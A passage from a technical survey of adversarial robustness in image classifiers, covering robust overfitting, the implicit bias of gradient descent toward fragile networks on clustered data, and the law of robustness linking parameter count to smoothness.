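| CIFAR-10 | 128/255, Euclidean | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, max norm | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
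| CIFAR-100 | 128/255, Euclidean | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255, max norm | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

In five of the seven rows, the standard risk fell slightly while the adversarial risk rose, so someone watching only the standard risk would have seen no reason to stop training. On ImageNet both risks rose, but that result is less certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, and its final error under attack varied by about nine percentage points from pass to pass.

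On CIFAR-10, robust test error began to rise shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Smoother schedules did not prevent the rise, and the lowest error each one reached was higher. Robust overfitting also occurred at every network width tested, although wider networks did better overall.

### Stopping early compared with other remedies

Rice and colleagues recommend stopping training when adversarial risk is lowest, a point one can find without looking at the test images. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, they set aside 1,000 training images and stopped when the error on those was lowest. The adversarial risk was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point as measured on the test images.

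Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress of more elaborate methods. TRADES had a reported adversarial risk of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. That figure came from a network saved soon after the first learning rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, the risk rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped early, reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack as the published TRADES result.

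They then compared early stopping with standard remedies for overfitting, again on the smaller network. Each figure is the adversarial risk in per cent at the best setting they found for that remedy.

| Remedy | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the absolute weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Penalty on the squared weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout (hiding a square of each training image) | 46.7 | 48.8 |
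| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-assigned labels | 40.2 | 47.1 |

By the end of training, none of these did better than the 46.9% from early stopping alone. The squared penalty corresponds to ridge regression, which removed most of the fragility in the simplest linear example. Here, a penalty strong enough to prevent robust overfitting entirely also kept the network from learning well. Only extra images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement.

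### Explanations of robust overfitting

One explanation is that the network first learns what is common to each class and later memorises wrong labels and unusual images. This fits the order in which Sanyal and colleagues' network learned. It also fits the slight fall in standard risk late in training, because memorising unusual images can help the network classify similar test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best point in training but not at the end. The network still classified them correctly without an attack, so it had not lost what it had learned about the classes. The paper attributes the loss of robustness to memorised noise that distorts the decision boundary. This finding supports the memorisation explanation, but other explanations also predict a loss of robustness without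 a loss of accuracy.

Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. Donhauser and colleagues found that regularisation can lower the adversarial risk of linear models even when the training data has no label noise. In image networks, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much milder at a training budget of 2/255 than at larger ones. The labels are the same at every budget, so the number of wrong ones does not determine how severe the overfitting is. A memorised wrong label might still do more damage at a larger budget, because training forces the network to give that label over a wider area around the image. The noise could also be in the images. A 2023 theory of two-layer networks by Li and Li attributes robust overfitting to random patterns in individual training images.

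Another possible explanation is that long training leads to a sharp minimum of the training loss, where a small change in the network's weights raises the loss steeply. Such a minimum may generalise poorly to new images. The evidence is mostly indirect. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lists several remedies based on this idea, including training against small changes to the weights and smoothing the weights. But these remedies may also make it harder for the network to memorise noise, so their success does not show that sharpness was the cause.

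A third possible explanation is a shortage of data, since Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy. The experiment with 500,000 extra images tests this directly. Severe robust overfitting disappeared, and most of the difference between the best point and the end of training came from large fluctuations between passes. These results only partly support the explanation, because the average risk at the end was still no lower than early stopping achieved with the original images.

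*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* studies training against shifts of the whole data distribution, a broader threat than separate changes to each image. This method overfits in the same way, which the paper attributes to the method not accounting for the difference between a finite sample and the true distribution. Correcting for that difference reduced the overfitting. Although a shortage of data explains why a network is less robust on new images than on its training images, it does not by itself explain why further training on the same images makes the problem worse.

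### A theory of very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, address the change during training. They use the neural tangent kernel, with the same matrix $K$ and vector $k(x)$ as in Hou and colleagues' formula for ordinary training. They replace the distance limit on the attack by a fixed amount of time, during which the attack moves each training input in the direction that raises the loss. With squared loss, this multiplies the error at example $i$ by a factor $e^{a_i(t)}$, where $a_i(t)$ measures the strength of the attack at training time $t$. Averaged over random starting weights, the prediction of an infinitely wide network is then

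$$f_t(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,y,\qquad \Xi_{ii}(t)=\int_0^t e^{a_i(\tau)}\,d\tau .$$

In ordinary training, every diagonal entry of $\Xi(t)$ would be $t$, up to a constant. Adversarial training therefore acts as if each example had its own training time, which advances faster when the attack on that example is stronger. If training stops early, these times differ across examples, and the network differs from an ordinary one. If training continues, they all go to infinity and the exponential term vanishes, leaving $k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}y$, the minimum-norm interpolator that ordinary training finds. Fu and Wang conclude that long adversarial training gradually undoes its own effect, which they regard as the main cause of robust overfitting. The argument assumes that the attack is weak enough for a certain matrix to remain positive definite.

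This conclusion depends heavily on the simplified attack, which starts at the original training input and follows the gradient of the squared loss. Once the network fits the label exactly, that gradient is zero and the attack stops moving. The attack that Rice and colleagues used starts from a random nearby point and can find errors close to an input that the network fits perfectly. The theory also conflicts with how real networks behave. Szegedy and colleagues found that ordinary networks fail under attack even on their training images. A network that was turning into an ordinary one should therefore do worse and worse on attacked training images, but in robust overfitting its error on them keeps falling.

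Experiments on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images give partial support. Fu and Wang compared three five-layer fully connected networks at an attack budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 21.1% for a finite network at the end of adversarial training, 4.7% for an infinitely wide network with ordinary training, and 21.9% for an infinitely wide network whose clocks they had adjusted using attacked validation images. Adjusting the clocks can therefore make a network considerably more robust. But the adversarially trained network had not become an ordinary one by the end of training, and at its best point it was more robust than the network with adjusted clocks. Fu and Wang suggest that nonlinear effects in finite networks provide the extra robustness.

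No single explanation has replaced the others. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites recent ones based on training stability, how networks learn over time, and the complexity of the functions a robust network must represent.

### The gap that remains after early stopping

Robust overfitting explains only part of the gap between the two risks. On CIFAR-10 with the max-norm budget, Rice and colleagues measured a gap of 38.0 percentage points at the end of training and 29.3 at the best point. Across the seven rows of their results above, early stopping removes 7% to 27% of the final gap, so what the network memorises after its best point cannot explain the rest.

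Some of the remaining adversarial risk reflects a shortage of data. In the smaller CIFAR-10 network, adding ten times as many images as the original training set contained, along with early stopping, lowered the risk only from 46.9% to 40.2%.

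## Two-layer networks on clustered data: which solution gradient descent finds

Training can produce a fragile network even when every label is correct and a robust network would fit the same data. The cause in this case is implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to select one kind of exact fit among many. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent selects the minimum-norm interpolator. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) analyse the effect of implicit bias on classifiers with one hidden layer.

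### Where training on the logistic loss leads

The network has ReLU units with weights $w_j$, biases $b_j$ and output weights $v_j$:

$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,(w_j\cdot x+b_j)_+ .$$

The network predicts a label of $\pm1$ from the sign of $f(x)$. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the parameters even after the network fits every label. Scaling all the parameters by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged, so only their direction affects the predictions.

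Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, found which directions are possible. They studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is too low to allow any errors, the direction of the parameter vector $\theta$ tends to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every training example }i .$$

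This is margin maximisation: it seeks the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1. The KKT conditions are necessary for a minimum, but a point that satisfies them need not be one. They require

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,s_{ij}\,y_ix_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates unit $j$ and 0 if it does not (at the threshold it can be anything between). Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 can have $\lambda_i>0$. The result holds for any width and any starting weights.

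For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training input, so margin maximisation favours robustness. In a network, keeping the parameters small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training inputs.

### Three networks that fit the same points

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, one along each coordinate axis, half of them labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. Their robust network has one unit per input. The unit for input $x_i$ has weights $2x_i/d$, a bias of $-1$ and the input's label as its output weight. Each input activates only its own unit, and must move by at least $\sqrt d/2$ to switch that unit off or activate another.

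The second network drops the biases and halves the weights. Its outputs on the training inputs are still $\pm1$, but each input now lies at the threshold of every unit except its own. An adversary can therefore slightly activate all $d/2$ opposing units at once. Adding $4/d$ times the sum of the negative inputs to a positive input changes the output from $1$ to $-1$, and this perturbation has length $2\sqrt2$ in any dimension.

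Merging the units of each class into a single unit, whose weights are the sum of that class's inputs divided by $d$, shrinks the parameters further. The table compares the three networks for $d=10{,}000$, where the inputs have length 100. The norms are the smallest possible after rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights without changing what the network computes.

| Network | $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ | Shortest shift that brings the output to zero |
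|---|---|---|
| One unit per input, with biases | 10,002 | 50 |
| One unit per input, no biases | 100 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no biases | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The biases that protect the first network also make its norm so large. With the same weights but no biases, its value in the table would be 200 instead of 10,002.

### Why one direction flips every training input

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every network that satisfies the KKT conditions. The $n$ training inputs have length $\sqrt d$, and the inner product of any two is at most $s$ in size, with $n\le(d+1)/(3(s+1))$. Let $c$ be the share of the smaller class, and let

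$$u=\sum_i y_ix_i .$$

Subtracting a fixed multiple of $u$ from every positive input and adding the same multiple to every negative input flips all the network's answers. This shift has length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}$.

1. Every training output is exactly $1$ or $-1$. An example with a larger margin would have $\lambda_i=0$ and so contribute nothing to the weights. The other inputs are nearly orthogonal to it, so they could produce its large output only with coefficients so big that their own margins would exceed 1, which would force those coefficients to zero.
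2. By the KKT conditions, the weights of a unit with positive $v_j$ are a sum of terms $y_ix_i$ with non-negative coefficients. Each term has an inner product of at least $d-ns$ with $u$, because its product with itself is $d$ and the others can cancel at most $ns$. Subtracting a multiple of $u$ therefore never raises the input to a positive unit. For units with negative $v_j$ the signs reverse, so it never lowers theirs.
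3. Some negative units may be inactive at the original input, but they are only slightly below their thresholds. A first short move along $-u$ brings them all up to the threshold or above it.
4. From there, further movement raises the total output of the negative units. Their combined weights cannot be tiny, since these units alone must bring the output down to $-1$ on every negative training input. A multiple of order $1/(cn)$ is enough to lower the output by 2.

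The vector $u$ has length about $\sqrt{nd}$, and multiplying it by $1/(cn)$ gives the stated size. If the inputs are almost orthogonal and $n$ is proportional to $d$, a shift of constant length flips the predicted label of every input. For random points on the sphere, the theorem applies to up to about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and the shift grows like $d^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithms. In both cases, a network with one unit per input withstands shifts proportional to $\sqrt d$.

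This theorem concerns only the training inputs and holds for any labels, so it gives no information about standard risk. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues used training sets of $\sqrt d$ to $d^{1.5}$ points in up to 1,000 dimensions. The same kind of shift, at lengths far below $\sqrt d$, flipped the predicted label of every input on the margin. At least 92% of the inputs were on the margin, counting those within 10% of it. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

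### Low standard risk on clustered data

Frei and colleagues extended the argument to fresh inputs. Their data form $k$ clusters, and all points in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, and each coordinate has Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma\le1$. They require at least $k\ln^2d$ training examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability.

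With high probability over the training data, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions then has a standard risk close to zero in high dimension. Yet a shift of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$ along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ changes the network's prediction on nearly every new input. Here $y_j$ is the label of cluster $j$, and $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one unit per cluster, weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of $-2$ is also accurate, and it withstands shifts of up to $\sqrt d/8$.

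A linear classifier shows how both properties can hold at once. If the centres are orthogonal, the classifier with weights $w=\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ outputs $\pm1$ at each centre, and $w$ has length $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $\sigma=1$, noise gives the output a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$, so an ordinary error requires noise of $\sqrt{d/k}$ standard deviations. An adversary only has to move the input by $\sqrt{d/k}$ along $w$.

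In 10,000 dimensions with 25 clusters, both numbers are 20. Random noise would have to deviate by 20 standard deviations to cause an error, which has a probability below $10^{-88}$, but a shift of length 20 is only a fifth of the length of the noise in each input. The shift changes the predicted label because the classifier's output depends on all 25 centre directions at every input, whereas the robust network's output depends only on the direction of the nearest centre. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained networks, though nonlinear, are also sensitive to all $k$ directions.

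When the clusters are tight, with $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, nearest-neighbour classification on the same training set is accurate and withstands shifts proportional to $\sqrt d$, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. Extra width does not help either, because the theorem holds at any width. A smooth fit may require many parameters, but having them does not ensure that training will find one.

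The harmful direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so the same shift works on nearly all inputs and on every network that training might produce. Researchers have observed both effects in practice and call such perturbations universal and transferable.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a different activation function can turn the same bias towards robust networks. They replace each unit's output $(w\cdot x)_+$ by

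$$\frac{(w\cdot x)_+^{\,p}}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

where $p$ is an exponent (elsewhere the number of parameters) and $p=1$ gives an ordinary ReLU unit without a bias. A larger $p$ weakens a unit's response to inputs that point away from its weights. They compare two classifiers on clusters with orthogonal centres, rescaled to length 1. The first uses ReLU units aligned with the average direction of each class, and a shift slightly longer than $1/\sqrt k$ defeats it. The second uses units with $p\ge2$, each aligned with one centre, and it withstands almost $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$ for any number of clusters, if the noise is small enough. That is half the distance between two centres.

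For $p=2$, the second figure follows from a calculation. Suppose an adversary starts at a positive centre, reduces the coordinate along that centre by $a$, and spreads a shift of length $b$ over the negative centres. The output becomes $(1-a)^2-b^2$ however the adversary spreads the shift, because squared coordinates add up to squared length. Reaching zero requires $a+b=1$, and the shortest perturbation that does so has $a=b=\frac12$ and total length $\sqrt{1/2}$. With ReLU units, spreading the same shift evenly over $m$ centres would have $\sqrt m$ times the effect of putting it all on one.

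The exponent $p$ also changes which network has the smaller norm. Suppose $K$ positive clusters must each have a margin of 1. If each cluster has its own unit, each unit adds at least 1 to $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$, so the minimum total is $K$. A single unit along the average direction has cosine $1/\sqrt K$ with each centre and gives a value of $K^{p/2}$.

| Exponent | One averaging unit, 50 clusters | One unit per cluster |
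|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ (ReLU) | 7 | 50 |
| $p=2$ | 50 | 50 |
| $p=3$ | 354 | 50 |

Margin maximisation therefore favours averaging for ReLU units and using separate units for $p=3$. This comparison covers only two networks, and training may converge to a KKT point that is neither.

Min and Vidal conjectured that training from very small starting weights finds the averaging network when $p=1$ and the network of separate units when $p$ is at least 3 but not too large. In the 2024 paper they proved only part of this, for training data consisting of the exact cluster centres and for early training, while the weights are still small. During this phase, a positive ReLU unit close to the average direction stays close to it, while a unit with $p\ge3$ does not approach it. Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the full conjecture.

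Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, later proved the claim about robustness for Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of equal length. They showed that, without training on adversarial examples, gradient flow with the modified activation finds a classifier that withstands the largest Euclidean attack any accurate classifier can.

### Changing the labels

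Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights and trainable biases. They showed that after a finite number of gradient descent steps from small initial weights, the weights of every hidden unit are close to an equal combination of its class's cluster centres. The network then classifies almost all ordinary inputs correctly but is almost always wrong under shifts of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

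They also trained a network to predict the cluster of each input, then combined its outputs into the original two classes. Each unit now aligned with one centre, and the resulting classifier withstood shifts proportional to $\sqrt d$. The softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities, suppresses weak responses from other clusters, much as a negative bias does. Without this suppression, separate ReLU units would not be enough to withstand such shifts, as the second network in the table of three shows.

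A fragile network can still fit the finer labels. Li and colleagues construct one that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but fails under shifts of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the robustness depends on gradient descent finding a different network. In this setting, gradient descent finds a fragile network with two labels and a robust one with $k$.

In experiments on real images, they divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and the handwritten digits into odd and even. For both datasets, deep networks trained on all ten labels were more robust at the two-group task than networks trained on just the two group labels. This agrees with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that finer labels improve robustness.

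### Training time and other optimisers

The KKT theorems describe a limit that training may approach very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$. The boundary converges to zero, the most robust position, but for almost all starting weights its distance from zero shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

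An implicit bias towards robustness can therefore still produce little robustness in practice. The theorems of Vardi and Frei also apply less directly to networks that stop training early, because convergence is slow. To get close to the limit in their experiments, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. The finite-time result of Li and colleagues is better evidence that fragility appears at realistic stages of training, although its proof requires a dimension of at least order $k^{10}$.

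Most large networks are trained with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the analysis of margin maximisation to steepest descent, a family of methods that measure step length in different norms. It cites evidence that the choice of method affects how robust adversarially trained networks are on new data. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two popular optimisers but leaves open how they affect robustness.

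### Fragility before training

Networks with random weights are already easy to attack. Daniely and Shacham proved this in 2020 for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) removed this limit on width for two-layer networks. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, a single step of length about 1 along the gradient flips the sign of the output.

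A random linear function shows where this length comes from. If each weight has variance $1/d$, the weight vector has length about 1 and the output on an input of length $\sqrt d$ is also about 1, so a shift of about 1 along the weight vector is enough to change the output's sign. For a network, one must also show that the gradient stays nearly constant over that distance. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to networks of any fixed depth in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Montanari and Wu (2022) extended it to other activation functions in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats random convolutional networks.

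*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found the same scaling in experiments on untrained networks, where the relative distance to the nearest adversarial example shrank like $1/\sqrt d$. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1.8% of the image's norm.

An untrained network predicts no better than chance, so these results do not show a gap between standard and adversarial risk. They suggest that a network is fragile when training begins and that training must remove this fragility. They do not explain why networks trained on clustered data are fragile, because the theorems of Vardi and Frei for that case hold for any starting weights.

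### How closely real data resemble separate clusters

Frei and colleagues require demanding conditions. With exactly orthogonal centres and $\sigma=1$, their inequality allows ten clusters only in more than 50 million dimensions. With $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, it allows nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions, but the noise in each input then has length about 1, compared with about 55 for the centres. The proof needs these conditions, but the effect also occurs outside them. Li and colleagues observed averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and $\sigma=1$.

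A more basic limitation is that the assumptions make the two classes linearly separable with high probability. A linear classifier would therefore be accurate on this data, whereas on most image problems it is not. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results also hold with many more clusters, when the classes are no longer linearly separable. The theorems also cover only networks with one hidden layer.

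Handwritten digits have some of the assumed structure. After subtracting the average image, Min and Vidal found that the correlation between two images is usually large and positive if they show the same digit, and small or negative if they show different digits. When they trained networks to distinguish odd from even digits, larger values of $p$ made the networks more robust to max-norm attacks and slightly improved standard accuracy. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. The modified activation also helped when the networks classified all ten digits separately, a task without the hidden subclasses that the theory assumes.

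Clusters are clearer in the features that trained networks compute. Min and Vidal confirmed this for photographs from Caltech-256, using the last feature layer of a network trained on ImageNet, and again obtained better accuracy and robustness with larger $p$. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate clusters of this kind to guarantee robustness. However, if the layers that compute the features are fragile, an adversary who alters pixels can move an image a long way in feature space. Well-separated features are therefore not enough for these theorems to apply to photographs, because the theorems define both the clusters and the attack in the network's input space.

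## How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Wide networks can be fragile on clustered data, and minimum-norm regression on noisy labels can become more fragile as it gains parameters. The strongest theoretical argument that extra parameters help is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). For a broad class of models and data, fitting $n$ noisily labelled examples smoothly in $d$ dimensions takes roughly $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as fitting them at all.

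A smooth model is one with a small Lipschitz constant $L$. An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can change its output by at most $L\varepsilon$, so $\sqrt{R_\varepsilon}\le\sqrt R+L\varepsilon$. A model that is both accurate and smooth is therefore robust.

### The conjecture for two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured the law in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, each labelled $1$ or $-1$ at random. By the conjecture, every network with one hidden layer of $m$ units that fits such data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$. About $n/d$ units are enough to fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant would then be at least order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it bounded would take about $n$ units, or one per training example.

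A smooth fit is easy to build with one unit per example. Random inputs are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, so the ReLU unit $10\,(x_i\cdot x-0.9)_+$ equals 1 at $x_i$ and 0 at every other training input. The sum of $n$ such units, each multiplied by its example's label, fits the data and has a Lipschitz constant of about 10 on the sphere.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when $n$ is of order $d$. The output must change by 2 between two inputs with opposite labels. But a network with $m$ units depends on the input only through $m$ directions, and two random inputs differ by only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ along those directions. The slope must therefore be of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ when $n$ and $d$ are comparable.

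They also trained networks on 10,000 random examples in 10 to 5,000 dimensions and recorded the steepest slope found among 1,000 random points. As the dimension $d$ increased, this slope stayed roughly constant in networks with $n$ units and grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ in networks with $10n/d$ units. Random points can miss the steepest parts of the function, just as random tests missed the errors on the two spheres, so these slopes are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants.

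### The law and its proof

Bubeck and Sellke replaced the count of hidden units by the number of parameters $p$ and extended the claim far beyond two-layer networks. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, and suppose that a model's mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\Delta$, so that it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such model in the class satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

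$$L\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

For an exact fit $\Delta=\sigma^2$, and the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The theorem requires that small changes in the parameters produce only small changes in the output, and that the parameters are at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. For some constant $\kappa$ and every bounded function $h$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

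$$\Pr\big[\,|h(x)-\mathbb E\,h|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\kappa L^2}\right).$$

The output of a smooth function therefore rarely differs from its average by much more than $L/\sqrt d$, even though the inputs have length about 1. Uniform distributions on the sphere and Gaussian distributions qualify, as in the earlier theorems on concentration. Mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions are also allowed, which suits data that fall into classes.

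The proof has three steps.

1. Write each label as $y_i=f^{\ast}(x_i)+\xi_i$. Expanding the squared training error shows that a model can get below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise. Allowing for sampling error, the average of $\xi_i f(x_i)$ must be at least $\Delta/4$.
2. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before seeing the data. By isoperimetry its outputs vary by only about $L/\sqrt d$, so its average correlation with the noise has a standard deviation of about $\sigma L/\sqrt{nd}$. The probability that it reaches $\Delta/4$ is at most about $\exp\big(-C\Delta^2nd/(\sigma^2L^2)\big)$ for a constant $C$.
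3. Rounding $p$ bounded parameters to a fine grid leaves about $e^p$ different functions, ignoring a logarithm in the exponent, and every model in the class is close to one of them. The probability that any of them fits is at most about $\exp\big(p-C\Delta^2nd/(\sigma^2L^2)\big)$. This is negligible unless $L$ is at least of order $(\Delta/\sigma)\sqrt{nd/p}$.

In high dimensions, a smooth function varies too little between random inputs to fit the noise, and a small class contains too few functions for one to fit it by chance.

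### Fits that reach the bound

Bubeck and Sellke construct fits that reach the bound, so it cannot be improved in general. In a simple version, each training input has a bump that equals the label at that input and falls to zero at distance ½. Random points on the sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so the bumps do not overlap. Their sum therefore fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ parameters.

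A smaller model can project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of $q$ dimensions and store about $nq$ numbers, so $p \approx nq$. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about $\sqrt{q/d}$, so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper. The Lipschitz constant therefore rises to about $\sqrt{d/q} \approx \sqrt{nd/p}$. This requires $q$ to be at least of order $\log n$, since otherwise some projected points are too close together.

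### Why the parameters must be bounded

Without a limit on parameter size, one real number could index a list of all smooth functions, and the parameter count would be meaningless. Bubeck and Sellke show that this can happen even in a three-layer network with an unusual activation function and one adjustable parameter, which can be as large as $2^{2^d}$. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most of order $d^{3/2}$, but it can fit at least three-quarters of the labels for up to $2^d/100$ random examples. For that many examples, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{nd}$, which is far larger than $d^{3/2}$.

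*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the original conjecture for two-layer ReLU networks without the condition, up to one logarithmic factor. Such a network is piecewise linear, with creases along hyperplanes. Creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change slope by at most $2L$ at a crease, so the sharpness of each crease is bounded however large the weights are. The proven robustness bound depends on the number of distinct creases, so duplicate units do not help. The question remains largely open for smooth activation functions.

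The role of depth is also unsettled. For a network with $D$ layers, the general theorem gives a lower bound of only $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. The factor $D$ nearly disappears if the product of the layers' largest stretching factors is at most polynomial. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) gives an earlier lower bound that falls exponentially with the number of layers. Bubeck and Sellke know of no network that gains smoothness from depth in this way.

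The law still applies to a large network compressed after training. If only $s$ of the $p$ parameters are nonzero, $s\log p$ replaces $p$ in the bound, so a small network distilled from a large one gains at most a logarithmic factor.

### Estimates for image collections

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 150 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set $\Delta/\sigma$ to 1, a model with 10 million parameters that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 4, in units where a typical input has length 1. The bound falls to 1 at about 150 million parameters.

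A network with a Lipschitz constant of 4 would still be quite safe, because moving its output from 1 to 0 would take a shift of at least a quarter of the input's length. But shifts of 0.02% of an image's length fooled Fawzi and colleagues' standard network on a quarter of the images. This suggests that the networks in use are far steeper than their size requires.

Bubeck and Sellke made their own estimates for two other datasets and called them highly speculative. For handwritten digits, $n$ is 60,000, and they took the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150 because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Under the law, a smooth fit then requires one to ten million parameters. They compared this with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The prediction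 is rough but much closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example. The comparison is also loose because the experiments measured accuracy on test images under max-norm attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 values in an image. Under these assumptions, a smooth fit would require 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were too small.

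This conclusion depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The plausible range is too wide to determine from the law whether any particular ImageNet model is large enough.

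### Other distributions and losses

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs in the unit ball. A smooth function's outputs may then vary by about $L$ instead of $L/\sqrt d$, which weakens the bound to $\sqrt{n/p}$. They present this as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for polynomially bounded weights. But the conjecture counts hidden units, each with about $d$ parameters, so their bound for $m$ units is $\sqrt{n/(md)}$, which is smaller than the conjectured $\sqrt{n/m}$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

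Their second bound, $n^{1/d}$, holds for models of any size. It arises because, with enough points in a bounded region, some lie close together and have conflicting noisy labels. In low dimension, no number of parameters can then produce a smooth fit, which agrees with Peng and Yang's finding that more data can make exact fits more fragile. In 3,072 dimensions, the bound is almost exactly 1 for any realistic number of images.

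Some distributions concentrate less strongly than isoperimetry requires but still have exponentially small tails. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves that the original bound still holds for them as long as $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most about $61n$. For much larger models, the bound weakens to order $n\sqrt d/p$, and Peter constructs a case where this weaker bound has the right order. A smooth fit may then need only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters.

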